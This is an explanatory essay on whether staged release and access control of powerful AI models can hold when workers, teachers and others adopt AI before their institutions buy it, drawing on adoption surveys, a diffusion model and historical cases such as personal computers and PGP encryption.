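# User-led diffusion and the feasibility of staged AI deployment

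## The question, the terms and the argument against staged deployment

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often release their most powerful models in steps. A few testers or trusted organisations get the model first, the public gets it later, and the model may have to pass tests along the way. Staged deployment is the general term for such arrangements. Meanwhile, many people start using AI before their employer, school or hospital has bought any. User-led diffusion is the spread of a technology through people who take it up themselves, without their institution introducing it. Employer-led diffusion is spread through tools that an institution selects, buys and introduces. The question is whether developers and governments can still release powerful AI in controlled steps when so much of it spreads through users.

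Workers can start using AI much sooner than their employers can provide it. A worker can try ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, on a web page. According to OpenAI's *The ChatGPT home page*, the service is free and, in supported countries, works without an account at first. The worker's employer may need years. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the office that audits US federal agencies for Congress, leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, and that approval alone can take up to a year. Security review adds to the delay. Three agencies told GAO in 2025 that they had waited for commercial generative AI because cloud services first need a government security authorisation called FedRAMP. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations, obtained that authorisation at the "Moderate" level in April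 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), more than three years after ChatGPT's public release, and each agency must still make its own decision.

Hospitals have similar trouble. In 2023, England's National Health Service (NHS) set out to put AI for chest scans into 66 hospital trusts, with contracts due that November. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, followed three regional networks, which signed in March, May and September 2024. Staff had to score tenders, answer legal challenges from losing suppliers and fit the software to local systems. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts had the tools running. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* records similar delays at five NHS hospitals that bought software for spotting spinal fractures. Clearance on data handling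 came 5 to 13 months after the contract, and the first patient's scan another 7 to 12 months after that, with one site dropping out. A tool that reads patients' scans deserves more scrutiny than a chatbot that drafts emails, so the comparison is not quite fair. But some of that time goes to checking the tool, and a worker who opens a chatbot on a web page skips those checks.

### How a technology spreads

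Diffusion is the process by which a new idea or technology spreads through a population. The sociologist Everett Rogers popularised the theory in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), drawing on more than 500 earlier studies, many of them about farmers. The share of people who have adopted something usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. A few people adopt it independently and others copy them. The curve steepens because each new user is one more person to copy, then flattens when few potential adopters remain. During the rise, the technology reaches critical mass, after which adoption sustains itself. A restriction is easier to impose while the curve is still flat at the start, because few users would lose anything.

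Rogers also distinguished choices that individuals make freely from choices that people in authority make for everybody. User-led diffusion consists of individual choices, whereas a company-wide software purchase is a decision made by people in authority.

The shape of the curve depends on what counts as adopting. Ryan and Gross's classic 1943 study of hybrid corn in Iowa found that adoption took more than ten years, and that farmers who had "adopted" the seed planted it on only a fraction of their land at first. In a passage quoted in oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor insist that people adopt software when they use it, not when it becomes available to everyone online. Adoption figures for AI also depend on how often people must use it to count as adopters. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 10,000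 employees in Germany and found that 64 percent used AI at work at least occasionally, but only about 20 percent used it often or always.

Which measure matters depends on the harm. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need the model only once, while the harm from clinicians relying on an unreliable tool builds up with frequent use. A developer directly controls only one of these measures, availability.

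AI enters a workplace through three channels: the user's own account, free or privately paid for; embedded AI, meaning features that a vendor adds to software or devices people already have; and institutional purchase. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, finds that employees use AI without approval through personal accounts, consumer tools and features inside the employer's own software platforms. Embedded AI is not always separate from institutional purchase, because an institution may get it with software bought for another purpose. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, bought a program for tracking building maintenance and got a chatbot with it. Officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra and that GSA had not listed it as a requirement. An institution can acquire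 AI quickly this way, but perhaps without contract terms that cover it.

Unsanctioned use, often called shadow AI, is the use of AI at work without the employer's approval, and it is only part of user-led diffusion. According to GAO, GSA lets staff use commercial generative AI with publicly available information. An employee there who decides to summarise a published report with a chatbot is therefore following the rules, but pasting in a personnel file would break them. Arntz and colleagues sort users by whether the employer introduced their main AI tool, so their informal users may include people whose managers know and do not mind.

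### What staged deployment includes

Staged release means making a model available to wider groups, or in fuller form, in planned steps over time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) recounts how OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it published in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the gaps left time to analyse risks, and that findings from the smaller models could guide decisions about the larger ones. The steps can also be different types of release. One interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggested publishing research papers first, then an interface for using the model, and finally the model itself.

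Access control means that whoever runs a model enforces rules on who may use it and for which tasks. The idea owes much to Toby Shevlane's concept of structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises structured access as offering capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke permission. Verified access is a form of access control that gives people or organisations fuller capabilities after the developer or another body has checked their identity and purpose.

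Deployment gating delays a model's release or use until the model has passed a test or someone has approved it. A developer can gate its own models, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework only 25 percent for proof that its safeguards suffice, partly because the company offered no such proof in advance. A regulator could also do the gating. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisages officials who authorise high-risk models based on independent tests and require the developer to add safeguards when the results are poor. Buyers can also gate the systems they purchase. According to GAO, US guidance on AI purchases encourages agencies to test a system before awarding the contract and directs them to get an official's authorisation before putting it into operation.

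Early access for a chosen group is hard to classify because it is both a staged release and an access control. It is a staged release because the developer plans to widen access later, and an access control because a rule keeps everyone else out until then. If the developer has no plan to widen access, it is only an access control. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets a model early, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access after an unflattering finding. The restricted releases of 2026 were of this mixed type when they created a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before the public does.

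How firmly any of these arrangements can hold depends on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it uses to turn an input into an output. Users of a hosted model send requests to servers run by the developer or a partner, and never receive the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the operator can monitor use, change the safety filters, cut off an account or shut down the service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes its release as irreversible. Users still need hardware that can run the model. *Beyond Release*, by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), puts the cost of the processors needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally at $200,000 or more, although small models derived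 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well on the same tests. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated it at six months to a year.

### The argument in six premises

The case against staged deployment runs as follows.

1. AI reaches people before their institutions buy it.
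2. Staged deployment needs institutions as its checkpoint.
3. Where the developer holds the gate, users get round it.
4. Substitutes arrive before the delay has achieved anything.
5. Developers and governments will not keep access restricted.
6. Once everyone has the model, nothing is left to gate.

Conclusion: staged deployment cannot work.

*Power to the people*, by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, expresses the idea behind premise 1. Karpathy observes that electricity, computers and GPS spread from governments or armies through companies to individuals, and that language models have reversed the order. He argues that organisations lag partly because a model with middling knowledge of everything adds less to a firm that already employs lawyers and engineers than to a person who is neither. He adds that old software, security rules, legal risk and bureaucracy slow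 organisations further. Karpathy is mostly describing who benefits, and he welcomes the reversal, whereas the argument against staged deployment treats it as a reason for worry.

Arntz and colleagues come close to premise 2 when they warn that innovation systems designed for change led by firms may miss diffusion led by workers. Institutions use procurement to test a product, negotiate terms and plan training, and a tool that someone simply starts using in a browser has gone through none of this. The worry depends on both premises. Early arrival would be harmless if the checks happened elsewhere, and checks inside institutions would still work if people used AI only after their institution had bought it.

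The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 only if institutions are the only gates. If some gates are on the developer's servers, those premises don't show that these gates fail, so the argument also requires premise 3. Solaiman lists some ways around them: authorised users share a screen, lend a password or pass on the weights. Premise 3 alone would be enough against a system that relied entirely on the developer's gates, but the argument against a mixed system requires all three premises.

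Premise 4 is more ambitious and, if true, would defeat staged deployment by itself. A substitute is another model that is good enough at the specific task that led the developer to withhold the restricted model. It need not match the restricted model at anything else. If the people denied the restricted model can always get a substitute before the delay has done any good, it hardly matters who controls access or how well they enforce it.

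Premise 5 would also defeat staged deployment, but in a different way, because it concerns the will to keep a model restricted. A developer able to maintain restrictions might still give in to customers, investors or a government that wants the model in wider use, and a government might drop a rule it could have enforced. "Cannot work" then means something closer to "will not last". The premise has to concern restrictions that end before they have served their purpose, since a staged release that widens on schedule has gone to plan.

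Premise 6 is a conditional, so it applies only if its first half is true. That could happen if users get round the gate, the restriction ends early, or the weights are released. Premise 1 alone does not make it true, because "AI" there covers any chatbot a worker uses, whereas "the model" in premise 6 is the particular one that somebody wants to gate. For example, hospital staff who all have free chatbot accounts may still have no access to next year's restricted model.

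### What "work" can mean

Whether the conclusion follows also depends on what staged deployment is for. One aim is to prevent certain people from using the model at all, or to prevent anyone from using it for certain tasks. Solaiman describes gating as a way to block high-risk or out-of-scope uses. This is a demanding standard when one misuse could be catastrophic, because gating then fails if even one person gets through.

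A developer may instead stage a release to gain time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* reports that OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company framework that lists staged release as a way "to prepare the external ecosystem". Even if no unauthorised person gains access to the model, the delay works only if people do something useful with the time.

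The aim may instead be ordering, which means deciding who gets the model first, though everyone may get it eventually. Its value depends on the first group's lead and on whether they can use that time to do something that still protects others after the lead ends. Unlike delay, which can hold everyone back equally, ordering requires treating people unequally, so someone must choose the favoured group and defend the choice.

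The premises weaken some of these aims more than others. If one would-be user in a thousand gets around a gate, prevention may have failed, but the delay still holds for the other 999. A substitute that appears after six months ends prevention, but it doesn't affect an ordering whose first group needed only six weeks of early access. Premise 6 describes a failure only if the aim was to keep some people from ever having the model. Repairs that a hospital's security team makes during a head start remain in place when everyone else gets the model.

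## How AI reaches people before their institutions buy it

The most detailed test of premise 1 comes from Germany, where Arntz and colleagues ran the DiWaBe 2.0 survey between July and December 2024. They collected 9,835 interviews, about three quarters online and the rest by telephone. Employers had no part in the interviews, which matters because workers may use tools their employers don't know about. About one in ten of the people sampled took part, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the German workforce by age, skill and size of firm.

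Sixty-four percent of respondents used AI at work at least occasionally. Only about a third of these users said their employer had formally introduced the AI application that mattered most in their job.

About 21 percent of all employees (a third of the 64 percent) had a main AI tool that their employer had supplied, and about 43 percent had one that they had taken up without their employer introducing it. Surveys of German firms put the share of establishments using AI at about 10 to 27 percent. Anyone relying on the firm surveys would have concluded that only a minority in German workplaces used AI.

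The 64 percent figure covers much more than chatbot use. Arntz and colleagues defined AI as programs and machines that independently do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, and their examples included the translation service DeepL, voice assistants such as Siri, diagnostic software, and robots that work alongside people. Some of these tools are not generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and some are years older than ChatGPT. Still, more than 80 percent of users worked with text tools, regardless of who had introduced their main tool.

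The survey also doesn't show whether workers used AI before their employers bought it. A worker whose firm never buys AI counts as an informal user, although there is no purchase for that use to precede. Someone who used ChatGPT privately for a year and then got a company licence may count as a formal user, although this is the sequence premise 1 describes. The first error overstates how often use comes before purchase and the second understates it, and the published figures don't show which error is larger.

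User-led diffusion had brought in twice as many people as employers had, but about the same number of frequent users. Among people whose employer had introduced their main tool, 45 percent used AI often or always, compared with 23 percent of other users. Given the shares above, frequent users in each group made up a little under 10 percent of all employees, or about a fifth in total.

### Why workers and firms give different answers

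Most of the gap between the worker surveys and the firm surveys probably comes from differences in what they count, rather than from secret AI use. Imagine ten firms, nine with 20 employees each and one with 820. Only the large firm uses AI, and half its staff use it openly. Three accurate surveys could then report very different adoption rates. A survey of firms would find 10 percent, because one firm in ten has adopted AI. A survey of workers would find 41 percent, because 410 of the 1,000 workers use it. A survey that weights each firm by its number of employees would find 82 percent, because that is the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI.

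*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared three surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau's survey of businesses found that 18 percent of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. A survey of executives, weighted by employment, found that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used AI, and 54 percent at firms that used large language models. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but employ about 27 percent of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. Large firms are also the most likely to use AI, so surveys that count firms show lower adoption than surveys that count workers.

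Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the last two weeks, so a factory whose accountant used a chatbot could truthfully say no. The bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the reported rate of AI use in manufacturing more than doubled, rising by 7.5 percentage points. It changed the wording again in October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was previously called AI. The new label seems to have made little difference so far.

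The surveys also depend on respondents knowing whether their organisation uses AI, and some do not. Around 10 or 11 percent of businesses in the Census survey answer that they do not know. In the second quarter of 2026, one in five American employees could not say whether their organisation had brought in AI tools, according to Kemp's report for the polling company Gallup, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*.

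Allen thinks unsanctioned use is probably no longer a major reason for the gap between the surveys, since executives themselves now report such high adoption. That is a fair argument about the gap, but a weaker guide to how much unsanctioned use there is. An executive whose firm has bought 200 chatbot licences will say the firm uses AI, whether or not another 500 employees are pasting documents into their own accounts. The two surveys could therefore match even if a great deal of use were outside the firm's control.

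Asking the same firm about both its own adoption of AI and its workers' use avoids most of these problems. The Census Bureau did so in a supplement to its business survey between November 2025 and early 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, around 10 percent of those approached. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in some business function, while at 23 percent of firms workers used it in their own tasks. At least 5 percent of firms therefore had workers using AI without the firm having adopted it for any function. The true figure must be higher, because some firms had adopted AI but their workers did not use it for their tasks. Even so, respondents could report only the use they knew about.

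The American figure of 5 percent of firms is not comparable with the German figure of 43 percent of employees, since a German employee can take up a tool independently at a firm that has already adopted AI for something else. But the American figures do suggest that much user-led diffusion takes place inside organisations that are also buying AI, and relatively little in organisations that have none.

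### The employers are catching up

The newest surveys show that workers' use of AI is still rising and that purchases are rising faster. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a quarterly survey series, the share of employed American adults who use generative AI for their job rose from 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of running survey results, gives 53 percent for August 2026. A higher figure is expected from Gallup because it asks about AI in general and counts anyone who uses it at work a few times a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that another research group's survey shows a fall in work use, so use is probably rising, but the surveys don't all agree.

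In Gallup's surveys, the share of employees who said their organisation had integrated AI rose from 41 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the second quarter and 49 percent in August. The share of firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey also rose, from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 25.0 percent in the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, according to the table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison calculates from the same survey that about 41 percent of firms with 250 or more employees use AI.

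Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, looks for payments to AI companies in its customers' accounts. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the businesses Ramp tracks paid for an AI product in September 2026, more than twice the Census figure for roughly the same month. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American business, and a business counts if it has one paid subscription in a month. But the data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, two of the main ways AI enters a workplace without a purchase.

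*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on firms outside the United States. It surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of the firms used AI. The figure was higher in a mid-2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consulting company McKinsey, where nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). However, more than a third of the respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the McKinsey survey is a poor guide to ordinary firms.

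Premise 1 therefore describes 2023 and 2024 better than it describes the end of 2026. When ChatGPT appeared, hardly any employer had a contract for such a tool, so people could only get it for themselves. Now a large share of workers are at organisations that already have some AI. An employer that subscribes to a chatbot doesn't need to make a new purchase to get the next model, because the developer can add it to the service. Employees may get the new model on the same day whether they use private or company accounts. The institution is no longer late, but it may have no more opportunity to test the new model than it had before it bought anything.

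### Schools

The original sequence is clearer in schools, because one survey covered several years. For *AI Diffusion Gaps*, Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 American school principals between December 2025 and February 2026 and asked whether teachers at their school had been using generative AI for teaching-related tasks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Six percent said yes for 2022, about 20 percent for 2023 and 90 percent for 2025.

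By June 2025, staff at 64 percent of schools had received some training on generative AI, so at least a quarter of schools had teachers using it before anyone had trained them. Written policies came later still. In a survey in the winter of 2025–26, 58 percent of principals said their school had no written policy on generative AI, and 76 percent said it had no licence or contract for AI-powered tutoring. The tutoring figure does not cover general chatbots, so some of those schools may have paid for one. About 90 percent of teachers and principals used ChatGPT, and around half used Google's Gemini.

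These numbers call for caution. Principals were recalling what teachers did up to three and a half years earlier. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the 6 percent for June of that year must reflect either earlier, much less popular tools or faulty memory. A school also counts as using AI if some of its teachers do. For particular tasks, principals estimated that only 37 percent of teachers used AI to plan lessons and 40 percent used it for administrative work. None of this seems enough to reverse the order of events. Campos and Singleton describe the process as decentralised and bottom-up, and a rise from a fifth of schools to nine tenths in two years would be very hard to explain by procurement.

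Few of these schools were trying to stop AI use. About 48 percent of principals encouraged students to use AI within rules, and 46 percent discouraged it without banning it. Teachers who adopted AI before their schools did mostly had the school's consent, or at least met no objection.

### How much of it is unsanctioned

Surveys of shadow AI often group together four different situations. An employee may use a private account with a manager's approval, in an office that has no policy, without knowing that a policy forbids it, or in deliberate breach of a policy. Only the last two are clearly unsanctioned, and only the last is disobedience.

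The 2024 *Work Trend Index* by Microsoft and LinkedIn reported a widely quoted figure, that 78 percent of AI users were bringing their own AI tools to work. This is a percentage of AI users, not of all workers, and the respondents were knowledge workers, who mostly handle information and use AI more than others do. Bringing their own tools didn't necessarily break a rule, particularly in 2024, when many employers neither offered an AI tool nor had a policy on using one. Microsoft also sells AI to employers, who are more likely to buy an approved tool if they believe their staff are already using unapproved ones. This doesn't make the figure false, but it is a reason to look closely at what the survey question covered.

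DiWaBe is better evidence because its researchers had no product to sell, drew their sample from employment records and gave a percentage of the whole workforce. But the 43 percent with an informal main tool could overstate or understate unsanctioned use, because it includes people whose managers don't mind and leaves out those who had an employer-supplied main tool but also used a forbidden one.

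Gallup found that in August 2026, 53 percent of employees used AI at work and 49 percent said that their organisation had integrated it. At least 4 percent of employees were therefore using AI at organisations that had not, as far as they knew, brought it in. The true share is certainly higher, because not everyone in the 49 percent used AI. Gallup drew a similar inference from its 2025 survey, in a passage quoted by HR Dive, that some employees were using personal tools or were using AI without knowing about their organisation's strategy. The employer has no control over the tool in the first case, but has only failed to tell its staff in the second.

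There is good evidence that user-led diffusion is common and that some of it is unsanctioned, but no reliable estimate of the unsanctioned share. To measure that share, a survey would have to ask all workers, not only AI users, which AI account, if any, they had used in the past month, whether their employer had a rule about it, and whether they knew the rule at the time. Respondents would also have to trust that their employer would never see their answers.

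An employee who uses a free chatbot with a manager's permission bypasses the institution's checks as completely as one who hides it. Approval therefore matters less for staged deployment than it does for the employer's lawyers.

### AI that arrives in an update

Embedded AI spreads differently because users don't have to look for it. The vendor usually connects its existing program to a model on a remote server and decides whether the new feature is on by default. In a business version, the customer's IT administrator can often block the feature, but may have to find the setting before the feature arrives. An update then adds a new button to the screen. Someone with a personal copy has no administrator and can only use the button, ignore it, or turn it off if the vendor allows that.

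When a software update adds an AI feature, the default setting determines whether the institution has to decide to adopt it. If the feature is off until an administrator enables it, enabling it is a decision much like a purchase. If it is on until somebody objects, the institution adopts it by doing nothing, which is how busy organisations respond to most software updates.

In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft began automatically installing its Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows computers that already had the desktop versions of programs such as Word and Excel. Administrators could opt out through a setting in their management console, but an organisation that missed the notice got the app without ordering it. Microsoft excluded computers in the European Economic Area, which shows that it could vary the default by region.

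Adding AI to software people already use can put it in front of more people, more quickly, than any other route. A chatbot has to attract its users one at a time, whereas a large software company can reach its whole customer base with one update. But not every computer with a Copilot icon counts as an adoption. Embedded features also make surveys harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether an employer introduced the AI button in an employee's word processor. The employer bought the word processor, the vendor added the button, and the employee decided to click on it.

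An embedded feature is also the easiest kind of AI to withdraw. The vendor can disable it for everyone with an update or stop its servers from responding. An administrator can block it for one organisation. If the model belongs to a different company, that company can cut off the vendor's access. Any of the three can act without the users' agreement, whereas only the developer can end access to a private account. None of them can undo what people have already done with the feature, such as writing reports or sending confidential data. A model that runs entirely on the user's device is also harder to withdraw, because it keeps working without the vendor's server.

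Agents that users install themselves are at the other extreme. An agent is a system that carries out tasks with some independence, by opening files, running commands or using websites. OpenClaw, a free open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, became very popular in late January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps. Users can give it access to their email, calendars and files. Nobody has to buy it, and no vendor turns it on by default. An employee who is allowed to install software can set it up in an evening, and it can then do much of what the employee can do.

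Some employers reacted within weeks. WIRED reported in February 2026 that an executive at Meta had told his team to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops. The software company Valere also banned it, then let its research team try it on an old computer. Valere evidently thought the agent might be useful and wanted to test it away from company systems. A purchase would have involved roughly the same check, but here it took place after an employee had brought the tool to the company's attention.

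Steinberger has no way to recall OpenClaw, because anyone can keep and share copies of the code. But the agent needs a language model to decide what to do, and many users connect it to a commercial model on a developer's servers. That developer can refuse the connection, so it still controls those users' access to the model even though the software around the model spread freely.

### What a delay does to the curve

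A simple model shows how the timing of a purchase compares with the timing of a release. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a formula in 1969 that produces the S-shaped curve of adoption from two numbers. The first, *p*, is the rate at which people adopt independently. The second, *q*, measures how strongly existing users draw in others. If *F* is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, then the speed of adoption at any moment is

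(p + qF) × (1 − F).

The second bracket is the share who have yet to adopt. The first is the rate at which they do so, which grows as there are more users to copy. Starting from zero users, this gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t)).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.4 a month. Nobody has estimated these values for AI. At first, non-users adopt at a rate of 2 percent a month. Once half of the eventual users have adopted, the rate for the rest is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 22 percent a month. The table compares a product released on schedule with the same product released three months late.

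| Months after the planned date | Released on time | Released three months late |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 0% |
| 6 | 35% | 11% |
| 9 | 67% | 35% |
| 12 | 88% | 67% |
| 15 | 96% | 88% |

If an institution starts a 12-month purchase on the planned date, 88 percent of eventual users will have already started by the time it has an approved version, so its checks will come too late for them. The developer's three-month delay, by contrast, shifts the whole adoption curve. Nobody inside or outside the institution adopts during those months, and each later level of adoption comes three months later.

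The two delays can overlap. If the institution begins its purchase during the developer's three-month delay, the approved version will arrive when 67 percent have started instead of 88 percent. With a five-month delay, it would arrive just before half had started. The developer would have to give the institution early access, or at least detailed information, so that it could assess the product before release.

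The result depends heavily on how fast adoption spreads. If both *p* and *q* were a quarter as large, adoption would take four times as long, and a purchase that took 12 months would arrive when only 11 percent of eventual users had started. Real adoption at work has been slower than in the table. Almost two years after ChatGPT's release, a third of American workers were using generative AI for their jobs, and it took nearly two more years for that share to rise another 12 percentage points. Teachers adopted it faster, but for a technology that spreads at the pace of the American workforce as a whole, an institution that bought promptly would have been ahead of many of its own staff.

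The curve describes a new product that people have to discover, but a new model often arrives in a product they already use. When a developer puts a new model into a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, many of them will have it that day, and there is no slow early stage in which an institution could catch up. The case for premise 1 is strongest here, and so is the case for the developer's delay, which holds back all of those users at once without any institution having to act.

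### Wide but shallow

These percentages count anyone who uses AI at all, and most of those people use it fairly little. The American survey behind the 45 percent also asked about hours. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, but it assisted with only 6.3 percent of work hours. Workers estimated that it saved them 2.2 percent of their hours, less than an hour in a 40-hour week. In Gallup's August 2026 survey, 16 percent of employees used AI daily, less than a third of those who used it at all. Executives also use it fairly little. In the four countries that Yotzov and colleagues studied, more than two thirds of executives regularly used AI, for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

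People who do the same work also differ in whether they use AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which of those they regularly used generative AI for. Four out of five occupations had adoption rates above 20 percent, but only one in six had rates above 70 percent. No task had an adoption rate above 70 percent, and for most tasks fewer than half of the workers who did them used AI. An institution that waits a year to buy an AI tool for a task will usually find that most of the people who do that task haven't started using AI for it.

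Employers seem to affect how intensively people use AI more than how many people use it. In the German data, people whose employer had introduced their main AI tool used AI more intensively, even when Arntz and colleagues compared them with others at the same workplace. The difference was greatest for tools that are expensive or need connecting to other systems. About half of these formal users worked with AI that produces diagnoses or analyses, compared with about 30 percent of informal users, some of whom may also have got that tool from their employer. Gallup found that employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI were 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. Neither comparison proves that the employer caused the heavier use, since employers may introduce AI where it is most useful and keen users may be quicker to notice a supportive manager.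 Still, a nurse can open a chatbot on a phone but needs the hospital to connect it to patient records.

This limits how far premise 1 supports the argument against staged deployment. When the danger comes from connecting AI to records, payments or machinery, the institution usually still has to make the connection, and it can test the system first. OpenClaw suggests that this may not last, because an agent with an employee's passwords can reach much of what the employee can. Shallow use offers no protection when one conversation is enough to do harm, and in those cases the institution was never in a position to check.

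The shallowness may also be temporary. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users applied AI to more of their tasks, and that workers who did a task for which AI was commonly used were more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn the technology and then apply what they learned to new uses. The share of work hours in which American workers had help from generative AI has grown by about half since 2024, from 4.1 percent to 6.3 percent.

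## What happened when earlier technologies spread through their users

Long before ChatGPT, people adopted technologies that the institutions around them had not approved. Office workers bought their own computers, programmers shared encryption software, and people with diabetes automated their insulin pumps. In each case someone controlled access to the technology, and what happened to those controls is evidence on whether user-led diffusion defeats them. Methamphetamine is a useful contrast, because American states placed new restrictions on the cold medicines used to make it, which pharmacies had sold freely for years.

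### Computers and phones at work

In the 1970s, a manager who wanted a financial projection usually had to ask the data-processing department, which ran the company's large central computers. Pocket's *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge*, a reprint of a 1984 article by the journalist Steven Levy, recounts how Dan Bricklin, a Harvard business student, decided to put the ledger on a small computer. The result was VisiCalc, the first widely used electronic spreadsheet. It came out in 1979 and sold about a million copies, according to *A Brief History of Spreadsheets*, and it gave many business people a reason to buy a personal computer.

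The data-processing department lost control over computer purchases mainly because the machines were cheap. Alastair Omand, who ran information systems at General Motors, explains in *A Perspective for the Chief Executive Officer* that many users could now approve a computer purchase on their own authority. Vendors responded by selling to them directly. In *From PC's to Managerial Workstations*, Laudon (1985) surveyed offices at 25 large corporate users of personal computers, mostly in finance, and asked who made the decisions about them. Individual users had the most say, and the data-processing department ranked only slightly above "no one". Laudon also cites a magazine survey of data-processing managers at 2,000 organisations, in which 70 percent thought they should have a part in buying decisions but only a quarter knew where all the personal computers were.

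Central control returned when users wanted to connect their computers. A standalone computer could work only with the numbers its owner typed in, and the company's databases still belonged to the central department. In Laudon's survey, managers in offices with many networked computers were much more likely to check the quality of data and programs. Offices that had owned computers for longer were no stricter. Laudon acknowledges that networking may not have caused the difference, since companies that preferred central management may also have built networks first.

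Trying to keep the original controls could have made things worse. Pyburn (1986), in *Managing Personal Computer Use*, studied eight firms and warned that tight control might drive users "underground", beyond the reach of any standards. Omand advised letting people choose their own machines but stepping in when someone started keeping a department's records on one.

Private smartphones followed a similar course. *Bring Your Own Device* (2012), a guide for US government agencies by the Digital Services Advisory Group and Federal CIO Council, sets out three ways to let employees work on their own phones. An agency can keep all its data on its own servers and use the phone as a screen, confine the data to a secure app, or let work and private data mix under minimum security rules.

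The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau gave staff only a screen view of its systems, so no agency data reached the device. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission let staff use their own phones if they installed software that could erase the agency's data from a lost phone. It did this largely because it had halved its budget for mobile devices. Both agencies let staff choose the device but kept control of the data. The guide includes them as success stories, so they are evidence that this approach can work, but not of how often it does.

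### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges, by which time nobody could have recalled the program.

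The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an expert committee's study for Congress, found that the export controls had slowed the use of encryption around the world because they shaped the software that most people already used. PGP's story alone would suggest that the controls had simply failed.

The main restriction was on key length. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys had no more than 40 bits, which gives about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 computer, which could have tried every key in 15 days. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 times as long, or about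 2,700 years. The exportable products could therefore protect data from a curious colleague but not from an intelligence agency.

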